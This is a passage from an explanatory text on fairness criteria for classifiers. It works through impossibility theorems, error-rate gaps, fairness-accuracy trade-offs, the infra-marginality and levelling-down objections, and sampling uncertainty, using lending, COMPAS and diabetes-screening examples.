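Demographic parity conflicts with equalised odds for a similar reason. In a group with base rate p, the share of positive predictions is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where the *true-positive rate* (TPR) is 1 − FNR. Under equalised odds, both groups have the same TPR and FPR, so their shares differ by (p_A − p_B)(TPR − FPR). If the base rates differ, the shares can be equal only if TPR = FPR, which means the classifier is equally likely to label actual positives and actual negatives as positive.

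Bargh and colleagues use an invented mortgage lender to illustrate how a classifier can satisfy both demographic parity and equalised odds and still have an error-rate gap. The lender preselects 30% of applicants in each group, regardless of whether they would repay. Of the experienced workers, 33% would repay, compared with 10% of the young workers. The lender is therefore wrong about 43% of the experienced workers and 34% of the young ones, a gap of 9 points.

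The condition for combining equalised odds with a zero gap is much less damaging, since even a very accurate classifier can meet it. But it removes the freedom to weigh the two kinds of mistake differently. A court that wants a lower false positive rate than false negative rate has to give up either equalised odds or the zero gap.

### Chouldechova's identity

The *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of positive predictions that are correct, so predictive parity means equal PPV. Chouldechova shows that for any classifier and any group,

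FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The identity follows from writing the ratio of false positives to true positives in two ways. As shares of the whole group, false positives are (1 − p) × FPR and true positives are p × (1 − FNR), so the ratio is [(1 − p) × FPR] / [p × (1 − FNR)]. Among positive predictions, a fraction 1 − PPV are false and a fraction PPV are true, so the ratio is also (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for FPR gives the identity. For the bank's group B, it gives an FPR of 4 × (10/72) × 0.9 = 0.50, which matches the confusion matrix.

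If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, p/(1 − p) differs between them and (1 − PPV)/PPV does not, so the groups cannot have both the same FPR and the same FNR. Chouldechova uses this to explain the unequal error rates of the COMPAS risk score. The score has roughly equal PPV for black and white defendants at the cut-offs in dispute, but 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended.

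An exception is a classifier that never makes a false positive. Its PPV is 1 and its FPR is 0 in both groups, and its FNR can be equal too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* states the exception too narrowly, as a perfect classifier. A classifier that finds only half of the actual positives in each group also qualifies if it makes no false positives.

Under the identity, two groups with equal PPV can still have equal total error. Suppose a lender has 150 applicants in one group, of whom 60 would repay, and 100 in another, of whom 50 would repay. It approves 50 people from each group, and 40 of each 50 repay, so PPV is 80% in both. In the larger group it makes 10 bad loans and refuses 20 good payers, which is 30 mistakes in 150. In the smaller group it makes 10 bad loans and refuses 10 good payers, which is 20 mistakes in 100, so the error rate is 20% in both groups.

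The identity affects how those mistakes are divided. The lender refuses a third of the good payers in the larger group and a fifth of those in the smaller one. It could truthfully report that its approvals are equally reliable and its error rates equal for both groups, but good payers in the larger group would still have reason to object to being refused more often.

### The theorem on calibrated scores

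Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores rather than yes-or-no predictions. They consider three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- The average score of true negatives is the same in both groups.
- The average score of true positives is the same in both groups.

The two conditions on averages are versions of equal FPR and equal FNR that need no cut-off. The theorem is that all three conditions can hold together only if the two groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

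A short proof uses the average score of a whole group. Let *x* be the average score of true negatives and *y* that of true positives, both the same in the two groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, because at every score *s* a fraction *s* of people are truly positive. Therefore

(1 − p)x + py = p, or (1 − p)x = p(1 − y)

If y is less than 1, then x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p). The left side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. If the base rates differ, y must be 1 and x must be 0. Every actual positive then scores 1 and every actual negative scores 0, which is perfect prediction.

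Kleinberg and colleagues also show that all three conditions can nearly hold only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The proof doesn't depend on where the scores come from, so it applies to a parole board's estimates as well as an algorithm's.

This theorem doesn't restrict the error-rate gap either, because calibrated scores can still have a threshold at which the gap is zero. If the signal in the simulation is normally distributed, that threshold is about 0.16, and both groups have an error rate of roughly 40% there.

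The impossibility results are not a reason to avoid aiming for a zero gap, partly because a zero gap is a weak requirement. It constrains one number per group, the error rate, while equalised odds constrains two, the false positive and false negative rates, and calibration constrains one for every score.

### Which criteria can hold together

Defrance and De Bie worked out which combinations of seven criteria are possible. These are the yes-or-no criteria in the table above, with equalised odds split into equal FNR and equal FPR, plus an equal *false omission rate* (FOR), the share of negative predictions that are wrong. They count a combination as possible if, across a range of unequal base rates, it still lets the entries of the confusion matrices vary.

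Every pair is possible. Of the 35 sets of three, only five are, and no set of four is. That leaves 12 combinations to which no further criterion can be added: five triples and seven pairs. Overall accuracy equality belongs to four of the 12. With unequal base rates, each one puts a condition on the classifier:

| Total error is equal, and so are | What this requires |
|---|---|
| FNR and FPR | FNR = FPR |
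| PPV and FOR | Positive and negative predictions are equally reliable |
| Shares predicted positive | The group with the higher base rate has more false negatives and fewer false positives |
| False negatives per false positive | Each kind of mistake is equally common per 100 members |

The condition for PPV and FOR mirrors the one for FNR and FPR. Defrance and De Bie solved this case numerically because their equation was hard to read, but it becomes simple if one counts mistakes by prediction instead of by true label. Let *m* be the share of a group that the classifier predicts positive. The group's error rate is m(1 − PPV) + (1 − m)FOR, so if PPV and FOR are equal across groups,

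D = (m_A − m_B)(1 − PPV − FOR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false omission rate (FOR) but different base rates, they must have different shares of positive predictions. The gap in error rates is then zero only if 1 − PPV = FOR. For example, suppose that a fifth of a bank's loan approvals and a fifth of its refusals are mistakes in each group. If 50% of one group and 35% of the other would repay, the bank would approve 50% of the first group and 25% of the second, and both error rates would be 20%. But it would refuse 20% of the good payers in the first group and 43% of those in the second.

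Demographic parity requires the bank to approve the same share of both groups. If the gap is also zero, the group with the larger share of good payers must have more false negatives and fewer false positives than the other group. Each difference, as a share of the group, equals half the difference in base rates. With the bank's original base rates, group B has 15 more wrongful refusals and 15 fewer bad loans per 100 applicants than group A.

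Two groups can have the same total error rate but differ in which kind of mistake is more common. Requiring treatment equality as well makes each kind of mistake equally common in both groups. People with the same actual outcome can still face different risks of error depending on their group. Suppose the rule makes 10 mistakes of each kind per 100 applicants in each group, and the base rates are 50% and 80%. The FPR is then 20% in the first group and 50% in the second, because the first has 50 defaulters per 100 applicants and the second has only 20.

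A combination can be possible in this sense and still not be useful. One of the five triples is demographic parity with equal FNR and equal FPR, and when base rates differ, only a classifier with no predictive value can satisfy it.

### Calibrated scores with equal error rates at one cut-off

Kleinberg and colleagues apply all their conditions to the scores, and Chouldechova applies hers to the predictions. Reich and Vijaykumar avoid both impossibility theorems by requiring calibration only for the scores, and equal false positive and false negative rates only for the predictions.

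In the simulation, separate cut-offs of 0.50 for group A and 0.30 for group B give nearly equal FPR and FNR across the groups. Suppose each person's score is then replaced by the share of actual positives among members of the same group who received the same prediction. In group A, the new scores are 0.73 for a positive prediction and 0.28 for a negative one. In group B, they are 0.54 and 0.13. These scores are calibrated by construction, and a common cut-off of 0.50 reproduces the original predictions exactly.

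The theorem on calibrated scores still holds. The average new score of true positives is about 0.60 in group A and 0.43 in group B. The predictions also still lack predictive parity. The method works because the classifier uses only which side of the cut-off a score is on.

In the example, the method works with any common cut-off above 0.28 and up to 0.54, but it fails at 0.60 because everyone in group B would receive a negative prediction. Reich and Vijaykumar point out that removing data from a model can make this kind of fairness harder to reach.

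Calibrated scores that give equal error rates can still be useless. If the cut-off is above both groups' base rates, for example, a bank can give all applicants their group's base rate as a score and refuse everyone. Those scores are calibrated, and the error rates are equal because nobody is accepted. Reich and Vijaykumar therefore add an algorithm that chooses the equal error rates that minimize the decision-maker's loss, then finds the most accurate calibrated scores that produce them.

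Their success with COMPAS did not depend on a trivial solution of this kind. The scores were the probabilities that each of 6,150 defendants would *not* reoffend, and the cut-off of 0.54 was between the groups' base rates of 49% and 61%.

Their other test used a United States Census Bureau survey to predict who would keep up with rent, mortgage and utility payments. They compared people educated beyond secondary school with people who were not, for an imaginary lender that regards a bad loan as ten times as costly as a missed good one. Here they required only equal true-positive rates, so that creditworthy people in both groups would have the same chance of a loan. Total error follows approximately from base rates of 93% and 89%. In each pair, the more educated group comes first:

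| Method | Good payers approved | Bad payers approved | Total error | Lender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data, most accurate scores | 79.5%, 66.1% | 34.1%, 25.5% | 21%, 33% | 0.517 |
| All data, calibrated with equal true-positive rates | 72.7%, 72.7% | 29.9%, 33.9% | 27%, 28% | 0.532 |
| Sensitive data left out | 60.3%, 51.8% | 20.2%, 23.0% | 38%, 45% | 0.591 |

Equalising the true-positive rates also reduced the error-rate gap from about 12 points to less than 1. About nine in ten people in each group were good payers, so most errors were false negatives. Requiring calibration as well as equal true-positive rates did not increase the lender's loss. Leaving out sensitive data, which many lenders consider fair, was worse for the lender and for good payers in both groups.

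Even with a common cut-off, the rule treats the groups differently, because the algorithm first converts scores separately for each group, partly at random. In the simulation example, someone in group B with an old score of 0.40 moves up to 0.54 and passes, while someone in group A with the same old score moves down to 0.28 and fails. Whether this is better than openly using two cut-offs is a legal and moral question.

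### Why a cut-off breaks predictive parity

Calibration within groups generally does not guarantee predictive parity, even if every score is the person's true probability, although both criteria concern what a prediction means. Benger and Ligett (2026) explain why in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*.

With calibrated scores, the PPV at a cut-off is the average score of the people who pass it. If the cut-off is 0.5, and most of those who pass score about 0.9 in one group and about 0.6 in the other, the PPVs will be about 90% and 60%. The PPVs can differ in this way even though a score of 0.6 corresponds to the same probability in both groups. The scores in the simulation are calibrated by design, but the PPVs at the common cut-off were still 73.1% and 68.5%.

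Unlike the gap in error rates, demographic parity and equalised odds hold for the predictions whenever they hold for the scores. If scores have the same distribution in both groups, the same share of each group falls above any cut-off, which is demographic parity. For equalised odds, the same reasoning applies separately to people whose true label is positive and people whose true label is negative.

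Benger and Ligett define predictive parity more strictly than Chouldechova does, as equal PPV together with equal FOR. Their method finds the most accurate classifier that satisfies it when scores take a limited number of values:

1. For each group, work out which pairs of PPV and FOR are attainable. The best pairs come from a cut-off, with a lottery for people whose score is exactly on the line. Mixing in random decisions that ignore the score gives weaker pairs.
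2. Find the pairs that both groups can attain.
3. Search along the edge of that overlap for the pair that makes the fewest mistakes.

A point on this edge is usually the best achievable for one group but not for the other, in which case the method has to make the second group's predictions deliberately less informative. On the COMPAS data, the best solution needed hardly any randomness and was very close to a simple rule that flags white defendants with scores of 7 or more and all other defendants with scores of 6 or more. Its accuracy was 0.677, compared with 0.681 for the most accurate rule without a fairness requirement.

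The loss of accuracy is tiny, but two defendants with a score of 6 would get different results because of their race. The two groups' total error rates can also still differ under this solution. By the formula for D in terms of PPV and FOR, the gap closes only if the rule's positive and negative predictions are equally reliable.

### Why no finite list of criteria is complete

An auditor cannot certify a model as fair by checking many criteria instead of one. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that no finite list of criteria is enough.

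Some fairness criteria compare an average across two groups. Demographic parity, for example, compares approval rates, which are averages of ones (approved) and zeros (denied). One theorem represents the whole difference between the groups' data as a vector in an infinite-dimensional space, and each of these criteria as a direction in that space. A model satisfies a criterion if the vector's component in that direction is zero.

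If the model satisfies every criterion on a finite list, the arrow is at right angles to all of them. Unless the groups' data are identical, the arrow has nonzero length, so the model violates the criterion given by the arrow's own direction. Adding that criterion to the list doesn't help, because the theorem applies to the longer list too. The result holds even when the base rates are equal, and versions of it cover criteria that compare people with the same true label.

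Requiring a score to meet several fairness criteria at every cut-off leads back to the older impossibility results. Matsui Smola and Smola show three results for groups with different base rates. A score that satisfies demographic parity and equalised odds at every cut-off carries no information about the outcome. A calibrated score that satisfies equalised odds at every cut-off must predict the outcome perfectly. No score satisfies both calibration and demographic parity at every cut-off. Their proof splits the difference between groups into parts for true positives, true negatives and base rates, much like the three-term split of the error-rate gap.

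The theorem shows that a finite list of fairness criteria cannot establish that two groups' data are identical. The remaining differences are not necessarily unfair, because the theorem allows a criterion to compare any feature of the data. Suppose a bank approves both groups at the same rate and has the same error rates for each, but applicants in one group are two years older on average. The bank violates a criterion that compares average ages, but few people would call it unfair for that reason. To conclude that a classifier is unfair, someone has to argue that the remaining difference matters.

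Matsui Smola and Smola acknowledge that a finite number of criteria can be enough if one cares only about a limited family of differences, and that their framework leaves out causal definitions of fairness and those that compare individuals. Their experiments also suggest that a few well-chosen criteria can cover much of the difference. They ranked criteria by how much of the variation in the data each captured, and on COMPAS the difference that remained after the best two was too small to measure.

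## What closing the gap costs

In one of the normal-score examples, closing the gap raised the overall error rate by about one percentage point. In another, it more than doubled group A's error rate. How much error rates rise depends largely on what information the algorithm has about each group. Liang, Lu and Mu (2023), in *Algorithm Design*, work out when narrowing the gap necessarily raises the error rates of both groups.

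### The fairness-accuracy frontier

Each algorithm can be plotted as a point on a plane, with group A's error on one axis and group B's on the other. In Liang and colleagues' framework, the designer chooses how to score mistakes. If every wrong prediction counts as 1 and every right one as 0, the coordinates are the error rates e_A and e_B. Liang and colleagues measure unfairness by the absolute difference between the coordinates, so algorithms with no gap lie on the diagonal.

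An algorithm here can be any rule that turns a person's data into a decision, including one that uses a lottery. If a bank picks between two algorithms at random, its average error rates fall on the line between their two points, so the reachable points form a region with no dents or holes. That region always touches the diagonal, where both groups have the same error rate, because tossing a coin for every applicant gives each group an error rate of 50%.

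One algorithm *dominates* another if it is at least as good on group A's error, group B's error and the gap, and better on at least one of them. The *fairness-accuracy frontier* is the set of algorithms that no other algorithm dominates. People who want lower errors and a smaller gap should all choose an algorithm on the frontier, though they may disagree about which matters more.

The shape of the frontier depends on the best algorithm for group A and the best algorithm for group B. The data are *group-balanced* if each group has a lower error than the other under its own best algorithm. They are *group-skewed* if the same group has the lower error under both. Skew can arise when the data describe one group more accurately, for example if hospitals keep better records on rich patients than on poor ones.

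With group-balanced data, the two best points are on opposite sides of the diagonal, and the frontier crosses the diagonal between them. Along the frontier, one group's error falls as the other's rises. The bank can't justify raising both errors on grounds of fairness, because it could shrink the gap by lowering only the higher one instead.

With group-skewed data, the same group has the lower error at both groups' best points. Suppose it is group A. Then even the algorithm that minimizes group B's error leaves B with a higher error rate than A. Narrowing the gap further requires raising A's error, and an algorithm that can't tell the groups apart will raise B's error too. The frontier therefore has an extra stretch on which both errors rise and the gap shrinks. Someone who cares enough about the gap could reasonably choose a point there.

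An example from Liang and colleagues shows how high the price can be. Half of each group is truly positive, and the only data are a yes-or-no signal that is right for 75% of group A and 67% of group B. Following the signal gives error rates of 25% and 33%. Let *d* be the difference between the chance of approval with a good signal and with a bad one. Then

e_A = 1/2 − d/4 and e_B = 1/2 − d/6

The gap is d/12, which is zero only if d = 0. To close it, the bank has to ignore the signal, which means it misclassifies half of all people.

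Liang and colleagues take no position on whether anyone should accept such a loss, but they cite an experiment by Fisman and others in which 31% of participants chose payoffs that were more equal but left everyone with less.

### Where the normal-score examples fall

A bank with a common threshold can reach only a curve in this plane, which starts at the point for approving everyone and ends at the point for refusing everyone. These are some points on that curve for two of the examples:

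| Base rates (A, B) | m (A, B) | Cut-off | e_A | e_B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.2 | 1, 1 | 0 (best for A, no gap) | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 0.5, 0.2 | 1, 1 | 0.69 (best for B) | 21.2% | 11.2% |
| 0.5, 0.4 | 1, 0.5 | 0 (best for A) | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| 0.5, 0.4 | 1, 0.5 | 0.41 (best for B) | 17.8% | 29.5% |
| 0.5, 0.4 | 1, 0.5 | 1.00 | 26.1% | 31.7% |
| 0.5, 0.4 | 1, 0.5 | 1.51 (no gap) | 35.1% | 35.1% |

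When the scores are equally informative about both groups, moving the cut-off from 0.31, the most accurate value, to 0 to close the gap helps group A and hurts group B. Group A's best point lies on the diagonal, so this example is on the border between balanced and skewed.

When the scores are less informative about group B and the base rates are 0.5 and 0.4, the data are group-skewed. Raising the cut-off from 0 to 0.41 lowers group B's error slightly. Raising it further increases both groups' errors by growing amounts. Going from 0.41 to 1.00 narrows the gap by about 6 points and adds 2.2 points to group B's error. Going from 1.00 to 1.51 removes the last 5.5 points of the gap and adds another 3.4 points to group B's error.

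*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* proves that the accuracy lost with each further reduction rises in this way for several other fairness measures, if the bank always uses the most accurate algorithm available. The same is true of the error-rate gap if the bank can choose between algorithms at random. It can halve the gap by choosing with equal probability between its most accurate algorithm and the one that closes the gap, so halving the gap never has to lose more than half as much accuracy as closing it.

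A more flexible algorithm can close the gap in the skewed example at an error rate of 33.9% instead of 35.1%, still without knowing who belongs to which group. It approves people who score between about 0.92 and 1.96 and refuses almost everyone else, including the highest scorers. A very high score is a more reliable sign of repayment in group A than in group B, so refusing those applicants adds more mistakes in group A. The rule is on the frontier, but a bank would struggle to justify it to the high scorers it refused.

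### Group-specific thresholds

If the algorithm may use group membership, the bank can set each group's rule separately. Liang and colleagues show that the reachable points then form a rectangle, with both groups at their lowest possible error at one corner. The frontier runs straight from that corner towards the diagonal, and only the better-served group's error changes along it.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, explain how to choose the thresholds for equalised odds using a *ROC curve*, a graph of the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every cut-off. More informative scores give a curve closer to the top-left corner, where there are no mistakes. The method has four steps:

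1. Draw a separate curve for each group.
2. Look for a point where the curves cross. There, both groups have the same FPR and the same FNR, usually at different cut-offs.
3. If the curves don't cross anywhere useful, choose at random between two cut-offs, as in the bank's lottery for applicants who scored 50. This makes the points underneath each curve reachable as well.
4. Among the points that both groups can reach, choose the one with the least costly mistakes.

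The chosen point is on whichever curve is lower there, so the less informative of the two groups' scores limits performance for both groups. Equal opportunity is easier to achieve because the bank can match the true-positive rates with one fixed cut-off per group.

The same graph also works for total error, although Hardt and colleagues do not apply this method to it. For a group with base rate p, points with the same total error lie on a straight line with slope (1 − p)/p. Moving the line towards the top-left corner lowers the error, which reaches its minimum where the line just touches the group's curve. Two groups therefore cannot share an error rate below the higher of their two minimums.

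In the example where both base rates are 0.5 and the scores are less informative about group B, those minimums are 15.9% and 30.9%. No common threshold closes that gap. Group-specific thresholds can, but only by raising group A's error from about 16% to 31%. With group B's cut-off at 0, the bank could do this in several ways:

| Rule for group A | FNR in A | FPR in A | e_A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off of 1.27 | 61% | 1% | 31% |
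| Cut-off of −1.27 | 1% | 61% | 31% |
| One of those two cut-offs, chosen by a coin toss | 31% | 31% | 31% |

The coin toss also satisfies equalised odds, since group B's FNR and FPR are both 31%. It decides the outcome for the 59% of group A who score between the two cut-offs. None of these rules helps group B.

If group B's base rate is 0.4, group-specific thresholds can give both groups an error rate of 29.5%, compared with 35.1% at the common threshold that equalises their error rates. A ban on using group membership can therefore raise the error rate for both groups. Liang and colleagues also consider a regulator who controls the data while someone else picks the most accurate algorithm. If the permitted data are group-balanced, banning group membership is worse for every regulator who wants lower errors and a smaller gap. If the data are group-skewed, some regulators could still prefer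 the ban.

### The infra-marginality objection

A more basic objection is that the gap may not be worth closing. Suppose half of group A has a 10% chance of repaying and the other half a 90% chance, while group B is split evenly between 40% and 60%. Both groups then have a base rate of 50%. A bank that knows these probabilities and approves everyone above 50% applies the same standard to everybody, but it is wrong about 10% of group A and 40% of group B.

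Corbett-Davies, Goel and colleagues develop this objection in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. They argue that legal and economic ideas of fairness concern the *margin*, meaning whether people close to the cut-off face the same standard regardless of group. Error rates also depend on people far from the cut-off, so they are *infra-marginal* statistics. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) illustrates this with two invented populations that have the same average risk but different false-positive rates at the same cut-off.

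The problem first came up in studies of human decisions. If minority borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, a lender may be holding minority borrowers to a higher standard, or the two groups may have different distributions of risk. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, designed a test to estimate the standards and the distributions together, and applied it to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina. They found that comparing success rates could give misleading results in practice. With an algorithm, an investigator can usually look up the cut-off instead of inferring it.

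Screening for diabetes shows what equalising can cost. If early treatment is worth 50 times as much as the blood test costs, doctors should test everyone with at least a 2% risk. Corbett-Davies and colleagues use a recommended cut-off of 1.5% and survey data on about 15,000 American adults:

| | Asian Americans | White Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Have diabetes | 11% | 9% |
| Screened at a 1.5% cut-off | 81% | 69% |
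| FPR | 79% | 67% |

These figures imply total error rates of about 71% and 62%, and nearly all the errors are blood tests for people who do not have diabetes. Cut-offs of 2.2% for Asian Americans and 1% for white Americans would screen 75% of each group. But doctors would then miss some Asian Americans at fairly high risk and test some white Americans with little reason to be tested.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that for almost every set of risk distributions, the best single cut-off gives the groups different screening and false-positive rates. The theorem doesn't cover total error, but much the same reasoning applies. A small change in one group's risk distribution can change its error rate without changing the best cut-off, so a zero gap at that cut-off would usually be a coincidence.

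The 2018 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* applies the argument to defendants in Broward County, Florida. If the best cut-off for detention is a 25% risk of violent reoffending, equalising false-positive rates requires cut-offs of 17% for white defendants and 31% for black defendants. (The paper swaps these two numbers, but says that white defendants would face the stricter standard.) Courts would detain some white defendants whose risk is below 25%, and release some black defendants whose risk is above 25% and whose likely victims live in their own communities.

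### When the risk estimates are skewed

The infra-marginality objection is convincing if the risk estimates are right. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept in the 2018 version that the estimates may be wrong. Police arrest black and white people at different rates for the same minor offences, so a model that learns from arrests can overstate black defendants' risk. A single cut-off is then stricter for black defendants. Some practitioners predict arrests for violent crime instead, where Corbett-Davies and Goel think this distortion is smaller.

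Biased labels distort the error-rate gap and make it harder to judge how much closing it reduces accuracy. A rule that makes more mistakes when measured against arrest records might make fewer mistakes about who actually committed a crime.

Leaving a variable out of a model can also skew its estimates. In the diabetes data, a model that ignores race underestimates risk for Asian Americans and overestimates it for white Americans, so its 1.5% cut-off is in effect 3% for Asian Americans and 1% for white Americans. Checking calibration within groups would reveal these errors.

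Checking that scores are calibrated and that everyone faces the same cut-off would not reveal every problem. For example, a bank could judge applicants only by their neighbourhood and ignore their income and credit history. If both groups default equally often within each neighbourhood, the scores are calibrated, and the bank can apply one cut-off to everyone while still refusing reliable borrowers who live in poor areas.

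Total error is more useful here than the false-positive rate. Corbett-Davies and Goel made the risk scores for black defendants less informative by replacing individual scores with averages. This lowered the false-positive rate, which matched the rate for white defendants only when the scores were barely better than chance. Averaging can't lower total error if the scores are calibrated and the cut-off is 50%. Averaging the scores of two people on the same side of the cut-off leaves the expected number of mistakes unchanged, and averaging across the cut-off raises it. A high error rate can therefore be a sign that the bank knows too little about a group, though the outcome may be harder to predict for that group even with good data.

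Hardt and colleagues use two lending scenarios to show a limit of all such measures. In one, the score combines an applicant's financial record with group membership. In the other, it is based only on wealth, which differs between the groups. The labels, groups and scores have the same joint distribution in both scenarios, so the error-rate gap is the same too. Many people would object to the first score and accept the second, but an auditor has to know what went into the scores to tell them apart.

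In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) recommend tracing a disparity to its source, which could be the outcome the designers chose to predict, the data they supplied, the rule itself, or a real difference between the groups. They give the example of teachers who write weaker recommendation letters for students of one race. An algorithm that has race as an input could learn that those students do better at college than their letters suggest, and correct for it. Fixing the data or the model in this way can both make predictions more accurate and narrow the gap.

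A single cut-off can also be the wrong policy when the estimates are good. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest that a bank could help to spread wealth more evenly over time by holding some groups to a different lending standard. This argument for different cut-offs is based on the effects of lending, and equalising error rates might not produce those effects.

### The levelling-down objection

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object that fairness methods often close gaps by making one group worse off without helping the other. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its designers first reclassify some uncertain Black patients as high risk. This catches more cancers but also leads to more unnecessary scans, and the designers stop when the extra false alarms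 become unacceptable, with a gap still remaining. They could close it by reclassifying some white patients as low risk, but more white patients would then have undetected cancer and no Black patient would be better off.

*Levelling down* means closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other. Raising group A's error from 16% to 31% while group B's stays at 31% is a pure case. Moving the cut-off to 0 in the equally informative example is not levelling down, because group A gains from it.

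This can happen without anyone intending it. Many methods look for the most accurate classifier that satisfies a fairness criterion, and changing low-confidence predictions reduces accuracy the least. Both groups have such predictions. Changing some in favour of one group and some against the other usually reduces accuracy less than raising the worse-served group to the other group's level, which would mean overriding high-confidence predictions.

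Philosophers have long used levelling down as an objection to *strict egalitarianism*, the view that equality is all that matters in distributing goods. Mittelstadt and colleagues repeat an example in which a lifeboat will sink unless one of its three passengers goes overboard. If only equality counts, it is better for all three to drown. Most egalitarians avoid this conclusion by also valuing welfare. Mittelstadt and colleagues object that fairness methods often apply the strict view by default, without an argument for it.

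Levelling down can also be insulting. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, and in 1971 the Supreme Court let the closure stand. Black and white residents were then equally without public pools, but the city had made clear that it preferred having no pools to letting them swim together.

Mittelstadt and colleagues accept levelling down in some cases. A college that spends far more on men's sport than on women's may be unable to afford the same spending for women, so equality requires cutting the men's budget. Levelling down can also be a form of protest. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the courts decided whether the state's marriage law was valid, and gay and lesbian residents saw this as support. Similarly, a developer could hold back a model's performance for the best-served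 customers until the company fixed it for the rest.

They think these justifications rarely apply to classifiers. Missing a white patient's cancer doesn't free up anything that would help a Black patient. Loans are a harder case, since a bank with a fixed amount to lend could lend group B the money it refused group A. But the benefit would come from the extra loans, and the bank would have to make them.

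A possible defence of levelling down is that it puts pressure on institutions. Hardt and colleagues argue that equalised odds shifts the burden of poor predictions from the disadvantaged group to the decision-maker, who then has a reason to collect better data. This argument is plausible for a bank that loses money on each mistake, but much weaker in the cancer example, where the mistakes harm patients. The pressure also doesn't help if better data are unavailable.

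Mittelstadt and colleagues propose *minimum rate constraints* instead. For example, a hospital might require the system to detect at least 85% of cancers in every group and leave any group above that level alone.

### Minimising the larger error

Another alternative, the *minimax* rule, is to make the higher of the two error rates as low as possible. Liang and colleagues call a designer who follows this rule "Rawlsian", after the philosopher John Rawls, who judged inequalities by whether they benefit the worst off.

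With group-balanced data, the minimax rule closes the gap. At the point where the frontier crosses the diagonal, lowering either group's error would raise the other's, so the larger of the two cannot fall any further. With group-skewed data, the rule chooses the best algorithm for the worse-off group and leaves the remaining gap open. The results for common cut-offs in the three normal-score examples are:

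| Base rates (A, B) | m (A, B) | Minimax cut-off | e_A, e_B | Both error rates if the gap closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.2 | 1, 1 | 0 | 15.9%, 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0.5 | 0 | 15.9%, 30.9% | No finite cut-off closes it |
| 0.5, 0.4 | 1, 0.5 | 0.41 | 17.8%, 29.5% | 35.1% |

The minimax rule needs a tie-breaker when the algorithm can use group membership. The worse-off group then has its lowest possible error at every point on the frontier, so all those points tie under the rule. In the example with equal base rates, a point where group A's error rate is 16% ties with one where it is 31%. Choosing the point with the lowest error for the better-off group breaks the tie.

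The rule can also add many mistakes in one group to prevent a few in the other. Suppose a bank has 900 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.4 and less informative scores for group B. Moving the common cut-off from 0 to 0.41 causes about 17 more mistakes in group A and prevents one or two in group B. Whether that is fair depends partly on why group B's error rate is higher. If the bank has neglected to collect good data on group B, collecting those data is the better remedy.

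A group can also have the higher error rate only because its outcomes are harder to predict. In the equally informative example, group A has the higher error rate at a cut-off of 0.31 solely because its base rate is 0.5. The minimax rule lowers group A's error rate by 1.1 points and raises group B's by 3.4 points, even if lenders have historically treated group B worse.

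## Estimating the gap from a sample

In the equally informative example, group A's error rate is 17.0% and group B's is 12.5% at a cut-off of 0.31. Those figures come from score distributions that are known exactly. A real bank has only a sample of applicants, and a different sample would give a different gap.

### The estimate and its interval

Suppose the bank tests its rule on n_A people from group A and n_B from group B, drawn at random from the people it will assess. Each estimated error rate, ê, is the number of mistakes divided by the number of people, and the estimated gap is D̂ = ê_A − ê_B. The *standard error* measures how much this estimate typically varies from sample to sample:

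SE = √[ê_A(1 − ê_A)/n_A + ê_B(1 − ê_B)/n_B]

A 95% confidence interval is D̂ ± 1.96 × SE. If the bank drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap.

With 500 people per group and error rates of 17% and 12.5%, the standard error is √(0.1411/500 + 0.1094/500), or about 0.022. The gap is 4.5 points, plus or minus 4.4, so the interval runs from 0.1 to 8.9 points and barely excludes zero. With 64 mistakes in group B instead of 62 or 63, the interval would have included zero.

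The trial with 100 applicants per group was even less precise. At a cut-off of 50, the gap was 12 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 23.7. At 70, it was −7 points, with an interval from −19.5 to 5.5, so the trial doesn't establish that the gap changes sign among applicants in general.

Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many people. To estimate the 4.5-point gap to within one point, the bank would need about 9,600 people per group. The margin depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. If the same 1,000 people were 900 from group A and 100 from group B, the margin would grow from 4.4 points to 6.9, and adding people from group A alone could not bring it below about 6.5.

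Many auditors use the *bootstrap* instead of the formula. They draw a new sample of the same size from each group's data, with replacement, and recalculate the gap. They repeat this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results is the interval. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), an evaluation of fairness corrections for a vendor's early-warning system, does this 5,000 times for each group and measure. One group had only 42 people, and its false-positive rate of 29% had an interval from 12% to 48%. These intervals treat the model as fixed, so they leave out the variation from retraining it on other data.

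Both methods fail for very small groups. If a rule makes no mistakes on ten people, the formula gives that group a standard error of zero, and every bootstrap sample also has no mistakes. But a rule with a true error rate of 26% would classify all ten correctly about one time in twenty. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) argues for methods that adapt to group size, partly because the bootstrap is unreliable in tiny samples.

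An interval also doesn't settle what the bank should do. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) criticizes audits that account for uncertainty because they usually just report it, without criteria for when to correct the model, monitor it, leave it alone or collect more data. The criticism is fair for an interval from 0.1 to 8.9 points, which includes both trivial and serious gaps. Collecting more data seems the obvious choice there, if the bank can afford it.

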